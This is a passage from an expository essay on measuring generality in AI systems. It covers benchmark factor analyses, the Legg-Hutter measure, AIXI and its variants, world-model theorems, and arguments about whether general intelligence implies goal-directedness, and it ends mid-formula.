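Eighteen scales would be redundant if the same models always scored highest. Psychologists have asked whether mental tests overlap in this way since 1904, when Spearman observed that people who do well on one test usually do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, $g$. Researchers use factor analysis and a related method, principal component analysis, to look for a few underlying dimensions that can reproduce most of the differences between test-takers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores.

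Unlike a general factor, which describes a population, the 2021 measure of generality describes an individual. In the maze experiment, no factor explained more than about 12 per cent of the variation, yet some participants were very general. A population with a strong general factor can also include a few extreme specialists. Tasks that every model solves or every model fails add nothing to a factor analysis, which uses only differences between models.

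Scores on AI benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, are strongly correlated. In *Benchmark correlations*, the research group Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found that the first dimension accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks.

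These high figures partly reflect the choice of models. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations. Differences in model size also raise them. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that the dominant factor in one large leaderboard's scores appears to be a proxy for model size. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reports that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. So much, though not all, of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing weak models with strong ones.

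Krakauer analysed models from different periods separately to look for changes over time. On four benchmarks, the first dimension's share fell from 92 per cent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent among models released from September 2024, when developers began to specialise models in reasoning. This could mean that AI abilities are starting to separate, but the later group contained only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor.

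### Agentic tasks

Agentic tasks, in which a model has to take many steps to get something done, may require a separate ability. *APTBench* (2025) found that general benchmarks were poor predictors of scores on agentic ones. The model with the best score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did worse on command-line tasks than many models with lower MMLU scores. A few models did well on all the agentic benchmarks, which suggested a general "agentic ability". But most models scored between 80 and 90 on some of the general benchmarks, which left little variation to predict from. The comparison also used the models' basic versions for the general tests and their further-trained versions for the agentic ones, so differences in the further training could explain some of the mismatch.

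Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in 2025, reports weak evidence of a second dimension. The first dimension accounted for about half the variation in the scores, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. The second was barely larger than one would expect in random data. Models that scored high on it tended to be good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic made Claude this way deliberately by focusing on agentic coding. If so, the dimension reflects a company's priorities at least as much as a natural division between abilities.

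Zhu's study tests the question most directly. It uses twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Four of them, which Zhu calls economic, cover paid professional work or multi-step work with tools. Complete results were available for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Zhu decided before the analysis to keep only factors that accounted for more variation than chance would produce in random data of the same size. Only one factor met this standard. The second accounted for 0.91 times as much variation as a single benchmark, and it needed more than 1.57 times as much. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor even after Zhu removed the effect of release date.

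When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks grouped together, but the factors overlapped heavily and the estimates were imprecise. Zhu also tried to predict each benchmark from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77 per cent of the variation in the economic benchmarks, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The three factors also improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks on average, so the extra information was not specifically agentic. The simple average predicted better than the three factors when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, although these methods fitted the economic benchmarks less well.

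On this evidence, agentic tasks do not form a separate factor, although a single score doesn't capture some real differences between models. The null result is not very strong evidence, since it comes from 96 configurations, which Zhu notes is a small sample for this kind of test. Other analyses of AI models have found three or even eight factors, partly because they used different rules for deciding how many to keep. Even a clear agentic factor would show only how well models carry out such tasks, and different measures would be needed to test whether they pursue goals of their own.

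Models that do well on one kind of creative task also tend to do well on others. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 81.5 per cent of the variation among 83 models across six areas of creativity. The factor remained after the researchers removed the effect of a reasoning test based on analogies between strings of letters. But one narrow test captures only part of a model's general capability, so the creativity factor may still reflect much of it.

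### Does generality need a hidden trait?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for a dominant factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at many apparently unrelated tasks, so developers who improve it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

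Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators don't need to know whether a real trait called intelligence produces good performance. They call the belief in such a trait realism and distinguish it from generality. Realism adds to their definition of generality the claim that a hidden quantity inside the model determines its performance on every task. They argue that the correlations between tasks could instead come from overlapping demands. For example, a model that reads well will do better with both contracts and medical reports. They conclude by Occam's razor that the hidden trait is unnecessary.

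They illustrate this with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises average performance across all three games and succeeds. The second tunes the robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all the games and fails because the games make incompatible demands.

The argument works as a point about definition, because we can measure how broad a system is without deciding what makes it broad, just as we can measure a car's speed without examining its engine. The robot story adds little, because it assumes that the games share no common athletic ability. If they did share one, the third engineer's approach might work best. The argument also doesn't show that intelligence is unreal, and Dhar and colleagues allow that it may exist.

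The cause still matters for predicting how a system will do on untested tasks. In the deep world, a high score on known tasks would be good evidence about new ones, while in the contingent world it would be good evidence only about tasks similar to those the developers worked on. Zhu found that an average of other benchmarks predicts most of the variation in a held-out one. This result fits both worlds, since developers may have worked on all twelve benchmarks.

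### How weights decide what counts as broad

Every measure of breadth also depends on how much each task counts. The arithmetic specialist had a capability of 5 and a spread of 5 on a test that was half French. If the testers make 90 per cent of the questions arithmetic, its capability rises to 9 and its spread falls to 3. Its generality rises from 0.2 to 0.33, although the agent has not changed.

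The Legg-Hutter score derives its weights from simplicity, but it still requires a choice because those weights depend on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter expected this choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that, unless the choice is restricted, it can matter a great deal even for AIXI, which is supposed to have the highest score.

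Their proof uses an environment built around the first action that AIXI would choose. An agent that takes that action never receives any reward, while an agent that takes any other action receives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so a suitable reference machine can give it 99 per cent of the total weight. AIXI, still using its original machine, then scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

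The same freedom can make almost any agent appear highly intelligent. Leike and Hutter describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen policy, but permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from it. The policy can be any computable one, including doing nothing. If this environment has enough weight, hardly any agent can do better than one that follows the policy.

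These reference machines are deliberately perverse, and nobody would choose them for a real test. One could rule them out by accepting only machines that a short program can simulate on some ordinary computer, but Leike and Hutter point out that this raises the same problem, because someone has to decide which computer is ordinary. An earlier attempt to find a natural machine mathematically had failed. The result means that choosing the right weighting takes judgement as well as the mathematics of simplicity, though it doesn't make all weightings equally sensible.

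In practice, testers make this judgement based on what people care about. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks that interest humans now or in the future, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, involves a similar choice. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low on it despite being very capable in its own field.

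Even when everyone accepts the weights, systems with equal totals can have very different profiles, like the specialist and the generalist that nearly tied in the example with three environments. Profiles can differ less when totals are close to the maximum. If a test gives equal weight to two subjects, with a maximum of 1 in each, an average of 0.95 means that neither subject can be below 0.9, and an average of 1 allows only one profile. But a high total rules out very low results only in subjects with substantial weight. If a subject counts for 1 per cent of the total, a system can fail it completely and still score 0.99. In the Legg-Hutter score, an environment that takes 30 bits to describe has a weight of about one billionth, so total failure there would barely change the score.

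AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, but Genewein and colleagues note that a more specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular set of benchmarks, though AIXI eventually wins as the set becomes broader. They also expect that real systems may have jagged profiles, well above human level at some tasks and below it at others.

Leike and Hutter's work contains an extreme example of two agents with nearly equal scores. In their version of the measure, later rewards count for less and less, so rewards after a certain number of steps hardly affect the total. An agent that uses a look-up table to copy AIXI's actions up to that point, then repeats a single action forever, can therefore score arbitrarily close to AIXI if the table covers enough steps. Unlike AIXI, this agent stops responding to what happens once the table ends.

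## Prediction and choice in the theory of ideal agents

AIXI keeps responding to events because it combines two older theories. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a method of predicting data from an unknown source. Decision theory describes how an agent can maximise its expected reward if it knows the probabilities. Hutter (2003) joined the two in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* by using Solomonoff's predictions in place of the known probabilities. AIXI is therefore the general agent most likely to divide cleanly into a part that predicts and a part that chooses.

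### A predictor for any computable data

Imagine a general-purpose computer running a program whose bits come from coin flips. Any particular 10-bit program comes up with probability $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024, and every extra bit halves the probability. An earlier paper by Hutter, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, defines the universal probability of a string $x$ as the chance that the computer's output begins with $x$:

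$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the computer, $p$ is a program and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits.

Suppose the data so far are 010101, and only two programs reproduce them. A 10-bit program prints alternating 0s and 1s forever, while a 14-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 16 times the weight, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 16/17, or about 94 per cent. If the next digit is 1, that rules out the shorter program, and all later predictions come from the longer one.

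Solomonoff proved that if the source has computable probabilities, the expected total error of these predictions stays finite however long the sequence runs, so the errors must eventually shrink towards zero. Genewein and colleagues add that no other method has a lower total error on average over all computable environments. However, no program can carry out the full calculation.

This predictor is extremely general but has no goal. It treats a string that records a famine the same way as one that records a good harvest. It never compares possible forecasts by their effects, and it would give the same probabilities even if publishing them would make them wrong.

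### The AIXI equation

An agent needs predictions that depend on what it does. Hutter therefore extended Solomonoff's method to predict what an agent will receive if it takes certain actions. Let $e$ stand for an observation together with its reward, and $a$ for an action. The predictor, $\xi$, averages the predictions of all computable environments, using the same weights as the Legg-Hutter score:

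$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The double bar means "given these actions", and $m$ is the last step of the agent's life. After a history $h$, AIXI chooses its next action as follows:

$$a_t^* = \underbrace{\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[\,r_t + \cdots + r_m\,]}_{\text{planner}}\;\underbrace{\xi(e_{t:m}\mid h,\,a_{t:m})}_{\text{predictor}}$$

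Each $\sum$ averages over what the agent might receive next, using the probabilities given by $\xi$. Each $\max$ picks the best action at that point, and $\arg\max$ returns the action instead of its value. The goal, in square brackets, is to collect as much reward as possible over the remaining steps.

Hutter considers the planner unremarkable. If the agent knew the true environment, the planner would use that environment's probabilities in place of $\xi$, which is ordinary decision theory. AIXI's breadth comes from the predictor. With a predictor that covered only chess, the same planner would play perfect chess and be useless at everything else.

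The reward appears in the predictor because $e$ includes it, but the predictor only forecasts rewards, as it forecasts everything else the agent receives. The planner chooses actions to maximise them. Without the planner, the agent would have a table of probabilities for every possible course of action but no way to select one.

### One predictor, opposite choices

Suppose a machine has two levers, and each pull drops one ball. The left lever gives a red ball with probability 0.8 and otherwise a blue one. The right lever gives a blue ball with probability 0.7 and otherwise a red one. An agent that has learned these probabilities will choose differently depending on which colour earns a reward of 1:

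| Colour that earns the reward | Expected reward, left | Expected reward, right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.8 | 0.3 | Left |
| Blue | 0.2 | 0.7 | Right |

The predictions are the same in both rows, and only the goal differs.

A slightly harder task shows why the equation alternates between averaging and choosing. The agent gets two pulls and earns a reward only if it ends up with one ball of each colour. If it pulls the right lever first, it gets a blue ball with probability 0.7. It should then pull the left lever, which gives the missing red ball with probability 0.8. If the first ball is red, it should pull the right lever again. The total chance of success is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.77. Starting with the left lever gives at best 0.72. The planner computes a strategy that depends on the first ball, using a predictor that models only the behavior of the two levers.

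The separation is less clean while the agent is still learning, because the planner's choices determine what data the predictor gets. AIXI explores when it expects the information to lead to more reward, and as Genewein and colleagues point out, it stops once it is certain enough. An agent rewarded for red balls might pull the left lever a thousand times and the right one only ten times. If someone then started rewarding blue balls, the agent would know little about the right lever, which would now be the better one. Although its method of prediction doesn't depend on a goal, it would have learned from data collected in pursuit of the old one.

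### Self-AIXI replaces planning with self-prediction

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues, including Hutter, proposed an agent called Self-AIXI that does not plan ahead. It has AIXI's model of the environment, $\xi$, together with a model of its own behavior, $\zeta$. The self-model is a weighted mixture of policies that the agent might be following, and it shifts towards the policies that best predict the agent's actual actions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, define the agent's choice as:

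$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\; V_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h\,a_t)$$

$V$ is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action $a_t$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI works out the best action for every later step, whereas Self-AIXI only predicts its own later actions.

In the two-pull game, suppose Self-AIXI at first predicts that it will make its second pull at random. It then expects to succeed with probability 0.52 if it starts with the right lever and 0.47 if it starts with the left, so it starts with the right. On the second pull, however, it compares the two levers and picks the better one, so it succeeds with probability 0.77. Over many games the self-model learns to predict this choice, and the predicted probability of success rises from 0.52 towards 0.77. The agent ends up with AIXI's strategy without searching through the possible strategies.

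Practical game-playing programs do something similar when they train a network to imitate the results of a search that takes a lot of computation, so that later searches can be narrower. Wyeth and colleagues see Self-AIXI as an extreme case of this. They suggest that Self-AIXI arguably also describes human planning, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

### Gaps in the proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal

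Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behavior eventually becomes as good as AIXI's. Their proof assumes that the self-model's mixture includes the policy Self-AIXI follows, because otherwise the agent might never learn to predict itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls this assumption crucial to the result. But the assumption is circular, because the policy depends on the mixture that has to contain it. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the original proof did not construct any set of policies that satisfies the assumption.

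Wyeth and colleagues defined a set of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own by using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the device. Self-prediction normally leads to contradictions. A program could query the oracle about whether the program will print 1 and then do the opposite, making any definite answer false. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random in such cases. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, so the oracle's probabilities are correct.

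Their repair leaves out another assumption, about situations the agent never reaches. In the playground slide example from Legg and Hutter's paper, climbing is worthwhile only if the agent then slides down. Suppose Self-AIXI's self-model gives a high probability to policies that would sit at the top of the slide forever. The agent then sees little value in climbing, so it rests at the bottom and collects the small reward there. It would choose to slide if it ever reached the top, but it never climbs and so never learns this about itself. The agent therefore behaves poorly even though it perfectly predicts what it actually does.

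Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, credit Cole Wyeth with noticing, in a July 2025 post, that the original proof relied on unjustified assumptions. They propose making Self-AIXI take a random action with a small probability at each step. On the slide, the agent would then occasionally climb, choose to slide down and correct its self-model. They prove that this version eventually comes close to the best possible performance if the mixture includes the agent's own policy. It can't fully reach that performance because it never stops taking random actions.

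### An agent that predicts only its own reward

Kim and Lee also introduce an agent that has no explicit model of the environment. Universal AI with Q-Induction, or AIQI, considers each action it could take now and predicts the total reward that will follow over the next several steps. If $z$ is a possible total and $\psi$ is the agent's predictor, the estimated value of action $a$ after history $h$ is:

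$$\hat{Q}(h,a) = \sum_{z} z\,\psi(z \mid h,a)$$

AIQI usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one. In the two-pull game, it would learn, without ever predicting a ball's colour, that starting with the right lever leads to an average reward of about 0.77.

The predictor is universal in the way Solomonoff's is, because it weighs many possible rules for predicting rewards and gives more weight to those that predict well. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI eventually stays within any chosen distance of the best possible performance. Like Self-AIXI, AIQI needs a mixture that includes the truth about its own behavior, which a reflective oracle can provide. AIXI has no such guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1, an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter implies that no deterministic agent can be sure of eventually staying within,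 say, 0.2 of the best performance in every environment.

AIQI does worse than AIXI at learning from someone else's experience. Suppose it studies the records of a player who always started the two-pull game with a good lever and then wasted the second pull. AIQI would learn what the first pull was worth to that player, rather than what it could be worth to an agent that used the second pull well. AIXI could use the same records to learn how the levers work and then make its own plan.

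| Agent | What it predicts | What it maximises | What it can reuse if the goal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Observations and rewards | Total reward, by choosing every remaining action | Its knowledge of how the world responds |
| Self-AIXI | Observations, rewards and its own later actions | Total reward, by choosing only the next action | Its knowledge of the world, but not of itself |
| AIQI | Its own total reward | Total reward, by choosing only the next action | Very little |

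Genewein and colleagues cite Self-AIXI and AIQI as evidence that a predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. But both agents still have a step that picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Without that step, AIQI's predictor would only list the expected rewards of different actions.

Moving planning work into the predictor also ties its predictions to a goal. AIXI's model of the levers would be equally useful to an agent rewarded for red balls and one rewarded for blue. Self-AIXI's self-model, however, describes an agent pursuing a particular reward, and AIQI predicts only that reward. Self-AIXI and AIQI therefore show that a general agent can do without long-range planning, but they are poor examples of general prediction without a goal.

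### World models inside successful agents

Even if AIQI can succeed without an explicit model of its environment, agents able to achieve many different goals do need to predict the world in one sense. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out a model of the world from them.

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. The agent sees the current state and can reach any state from any other. It receives a goal, which may be a sequence of things to achieve or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer. The depth of a goal, $n$, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

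The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its chance of achieving each goal up to depth $n$ only has to be at least a certain fraction of the best possible chance:

$$P(\text{success}\mid\pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success}\mid\pi')$$

This condition is called a regret bound. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best possible policy would succeed half the time, the agent must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time.

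To extract the model, the researcher gives the agent choices between two incompatible goals. With the levers, the agent might have to bet on the result of 100 pulls of the left lever. Pulling the left lever first is a bet that at most 50 of the next 100 balls will be red, and pulling the right lever first is a bet that more than 50 will be. A good agent bets on more than 50. The researcher repeats the choice with thresholds of 60, 70 and so on. The agent changes its bet at around 80, so it acts as though the probability of red were about 0.8. The researcher needs to see only the agent's choices, not its internal workings.

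If $p$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{p}$ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that:

$$|\hat{p}-p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.8 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.13 at depth 21 and 0.04 at depth 201. Even an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals the probability to within about 0.13 at depth 201. For rare events, the bound can exceed the probability itself. If an event has a probability of 0.001 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the bound at depth 201 is about 0.003, so an agent could meet the condition while treating the event as impossible.

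Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and this error fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents that choose actions only for their immediate outcomes. If an agent pulls the left lever when asked for red and the right lever when asked for blue, its choices show which lever is better for each colour, but the chances of red could be 0.8 on the left and 0.3 on the right, or 0.02 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices about immediate outcomes put no useful limit on any individual probability.

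AIQI doesn't contradict the theorem, because it pursues a single reward rather than whatever goal someone gives it. "Model-free" also means only that an agent's design includes no explicit model, while the theorem concerns what can be inferred from the agent's choices. A complete world model can be recovered from the choices of any agent that is good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, but not necessarily from those of an agent that is very good at one thing. Breadth is therefore more closely tied to prediction than skill at a single goal is.

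### Randomness and hidden information

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions but requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two bets would always have at least half the best possible chance of winning, and its choices would reveal nothing. Allowing randomness also weakens the guarantee. In the lever example at depth 201, with a $\delta$ of 0.1, the maximum error rises from about 0.04 to 0.07.

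The result for hidden information holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent can achieve such a goal without knowing that it has done so, but it still has to know the probabilities to choose the better bet. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden world. The proof also assumes that the agent has unlimited time, so that after placing its bet it can wander at random until it reaches the relevant state. A penalty for delay might make the theorem false.

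Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals, each offering a choice between only two sequences, are enough for agents that do not act at random. This matters because no real agent is likely to meet the original condition of doing well at every possible goal up to some depth.

### From goals to a model, but not back

Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two familiar problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives an agent's goal from a world model and the agent's policy. Their own method derives the world model from the agent's policy and goals.

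A world model alone therefore determines neither a goal nor a policy, even though success at many goals implies a world model. The lever probabilities are consistent with wanting red balls, wanting blue balls or wanting nothing. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate model can support good policies for any well-defined objective, which makes it useful to an agent but doesn't make it an agent.

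The theorem also does not show that general agents have goals of their own, since in its set-up the agent acts on whichever goal it is given. The theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, either. It proves only that the agent's choices contain the information in the model.

### Is prediction the same as achievement?

Some researchers nevertheless treat prediction and success as equivalent. Gamez (2025), in *P*, proposes a universal measure of intelligence based on prediction. According to Chen, Gamez equates an AI agent's predictive ability with its ability to achieve goals. If a system's only task is to label images correctly, its output is its prediction, so predicting well and achieving the goal are the same thing. Chen points out that this works only for systems with a single goal, and doubts that it holds when a system has several goals or creates new ones.

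Even with one goal, the equivalence fails once predicting and acting are separate steps. Chen imagines two people who both predict rain, but only one takes an umbrella. The other gets wet despite predicting equally well, which is why Chen's definition also requires the ability to benefit from predictions. In the lever example, an agent that knew the exact probabilities but pulled levers at random would get a red ball 55 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for an agent that used its knowledge.

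Success doesn't require accurate prediction either, because better predictions help only when they change a choice. An agent that wants a red ball would still pull the left lever if it believed the chances of red were 0.6 for the left lever and 0.5 for the right, instead of the true 0.8 and 0.3.

Gamez's claim is still partly right. If an agent's estimate of each action's value is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and it picks the action with the highest estimate, its choice is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. Accurate enough prediction therefore guarantees success for an agent that already has a goal and a working planner. Without that condition, the claim would imply that a weather forecasting system is an agent that achieves goals.

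### Pretraining and planning as an approximation to AIXI

Genewein and colleagues use AIXI's structure to interpret modern AI. Developers first train a large language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. For each piece of text, the model receives a penalty of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what came next. The penalty is about 0.32 bits when $p$ is 0.8 and about 2.32 bits when $p$ is 0.2. The same formula gives the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions, so better prediction means better compression.

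Solomonoff induction also favours short descriptions of the data. Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest viewing pretraining as a way to approximate universal compression, with an approximation that is limited but improves with scale. Following AIXI, one would turn the predictor into a general agent by adding explicit planning and decision-making, including search while the system is in use. On this view, most of the system's breadth comes from pretraining, and the goal enters at the planning stage.

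The comparison is useful but imperfect, because AIXI's predictor learns from the results of AIXI's own actions, while a language model in pretraining learns mostly from records of what people did and saw. In such records, open umbrellas are correlated with rain. A planner with the goal of making it rain would open umbrellas if it treated that correlation as causal. Language models also train on explanations of what causes rain, so they need not make this mistake, but a model that predicts text accurately may still fail to predict the effects of an agent's own actions.

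Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments are not conclusive and that current models are still weak at continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. They also leave open how closely today's scaffolds match AIXI's planner, and to what extent further training with rewards teaches models to make decisions internally. In a scaffold, the planner is separate code that an engineer can inspect or remove. If a model has learned to plan internally, the same network predicts and chooses, so an engineer cannot simply delete the $\max$.

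## Does generality require goals?

Engineers can leave the planner out of a system only if the system stays general without it. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent needs the information in a world model to succeed at many multi-step goals, but the agents in their theorem received each goal from someone else. Several writers have gone further, arguing that a system that becomes generally intelligent will have goals as a result. Judging their arguments requires a way to tell whether a system has a goal or just performs well.

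### How to recognise a goal-directed system

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses the minimax algorithm. It takes the rules as input, works through every possible continuation assuming the opponent plays perfectly, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up each position in a table of stored moves. The two play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The minimax program still plays perfectly, while the table keeps giving the old moves and loses to any halfway competent opponent.

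Shah takes "this system pursues a goal" to be a prediction that in new situations the system will do whatever best achieves that goal. Searching through possible actions is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. A program could search for an action whose name begins with "A", and people are goal-directed without having a goal written into their brains. Shah does not want "carry out exactly this policy" to count as a goal, but admits having no theory that separates it from real goals such as human well-being.

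Reversing the rules tests both whether a system pursues a goal and whether it can take up a new one. A program could search as the minimax program does but have a permanently fixed goal of getting three in a row. Under the reversed rules it would lose as badly as the table, even though it pursued its goal as efficiently as ever. A better way to detect a goal is to keep the goal the same and change the obstacles, for example by blocking one square of the board. Both searching programs would find new ways to make a line, but the table would have no entry for the position. Reversing the rules is a better test of whether a system takes up a newly assigned goal.

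*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a similar test from Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that would change its policy if it knew that its actions had different effects. Suppose someone rewires the machine with two levers so that the right lever now usually gives red balls, and tells the system about the change. A system whose goal is to get red balls will switch levers, but a mechanism that always pulls the left lever will not.

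Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Ngo first separates what designers or evolution selected a system to do well from what the system itself wants to achieve. Insects, for instance, contribute to complex societies without understanding that they do so. Ngo then lists six traits that make a system more goal-directed:

| Trait | What it means | How a system could lack it |
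|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | It understands that it is part of the world and affects it | Its model of physics leaves out the system itself |
| Planning | It considers many courses of action, including long ones | It considers only one fixed type of plan |
| Consequentialism | It ranks plans by their outcomes | It follows certain rules whatever happens |
| Scale | It takes distant and long-term effects into account | It cares only about small, local events |
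| Coherence | All of it works towards the plan it judges best | Its parts pull in different directions |
| Flexibility | It changes its plans as circumstances change | It can carry out a plan but not rethink it |

A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satnav has a little consequentialism, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. Ngo could imagine a language model that answers questions no human can answer but has none of the six traits. He compared it to the human visual system, which does very useful work without being very goal-directed.

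Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a formal test that needs only a record of behavior. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some things mechanically and others by beliefs and desires, whichever works better. An observer compares two families of explanations. A device maps each situation directly to an action, while an agent has a goal and usually takes the action that best serves it. If the observer starts out undecided between the two families, Bayes' rule gives:

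$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behavior}) = \frac{P(\text{behavior}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behavior}\mid\text{agent}) + P(\text{behavior}\mid\text{device})}$$

The experiment used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Devices react only to the last move and to what is directly in front of the triangle. Agents head for one of the balloons but sometimes make mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had a probability of about 1 in 82,000 under the agent family and about 1 in 77 million under the device family, so the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, instead of the minimum of 36, also counted as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach. Triangles that ran in circles or followed the walls counted as devices.

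Whether an observer judges a system to be an agent or a device depends on which goals they consider. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When each agent could have only one goal, the device family made this path about a trillion times more probable than the agent family did. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals partway, the agent family made the path more probable, by an even larger factor.

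A system can also pass this test without looking ahead. AlphaGo's policy network, the part that suggests moves, plays well even without search, and "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the reading is below the setting" is about as short as "keep the room close to the setting". The test couldn't distinguish Shah's two tic-tac-toe players using records of ordinary games, because they behave identically until the rules change.

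### The coherence argument

The best-known argument that intelligence brings goals with it comes from decision theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did much to popularise its main steps:

1. If a system's preferences are inconsistent, others can exploit it, or it wastes resources without anyone's help.
2. A very capable system would find and correct any inconsistency that people could notice.
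3. A system with consistent preferences chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.
4. A system that maximises expected utility pursues goals.

For example, suppose a system prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one it prefers. Starting with tea, it pays a penny to swap it for juice, another to swap the juice for coffee and a third to get the tea back. It now has the drink it started with and is three pennies poorer.

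The third step relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a system's choices between gambles satisfy a few axioms, one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the system always chooses the gamble with the highest average utility. Suppose tea has a utility of 1, coffee 0.6 and juice 0. The system would choose coffee over an even chance of tea or juice, which has an average utility of 0.5. But it would choose a 70 per cent chance of tea and a 30 per cent chance of juice over coffee, because that gamble has an average utility of 0.7.

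One of the axioms is that preferences are complete, meaning that, given any two options, the system either prefers one or values them equally. EJT, a writer on LessWrong, argues that no theorem shows that a system needs complete preferences to avoid strategies that are clearly worse than an available alternative. Imagine a system that can't rank a painting against a violin, even if someone adds ten dollars to the painting. It might trade the painting and the ten dollars for the violin, then trade the violin for the painting alone, and so lose ten dollars. But it can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. Its choices would then be sensible even though its preferences are incomplete.

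Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, attacks the last step instead. Take any policy $\pi$ at all, and define the utility of taking action $a$ after history $h$ as:

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes action } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

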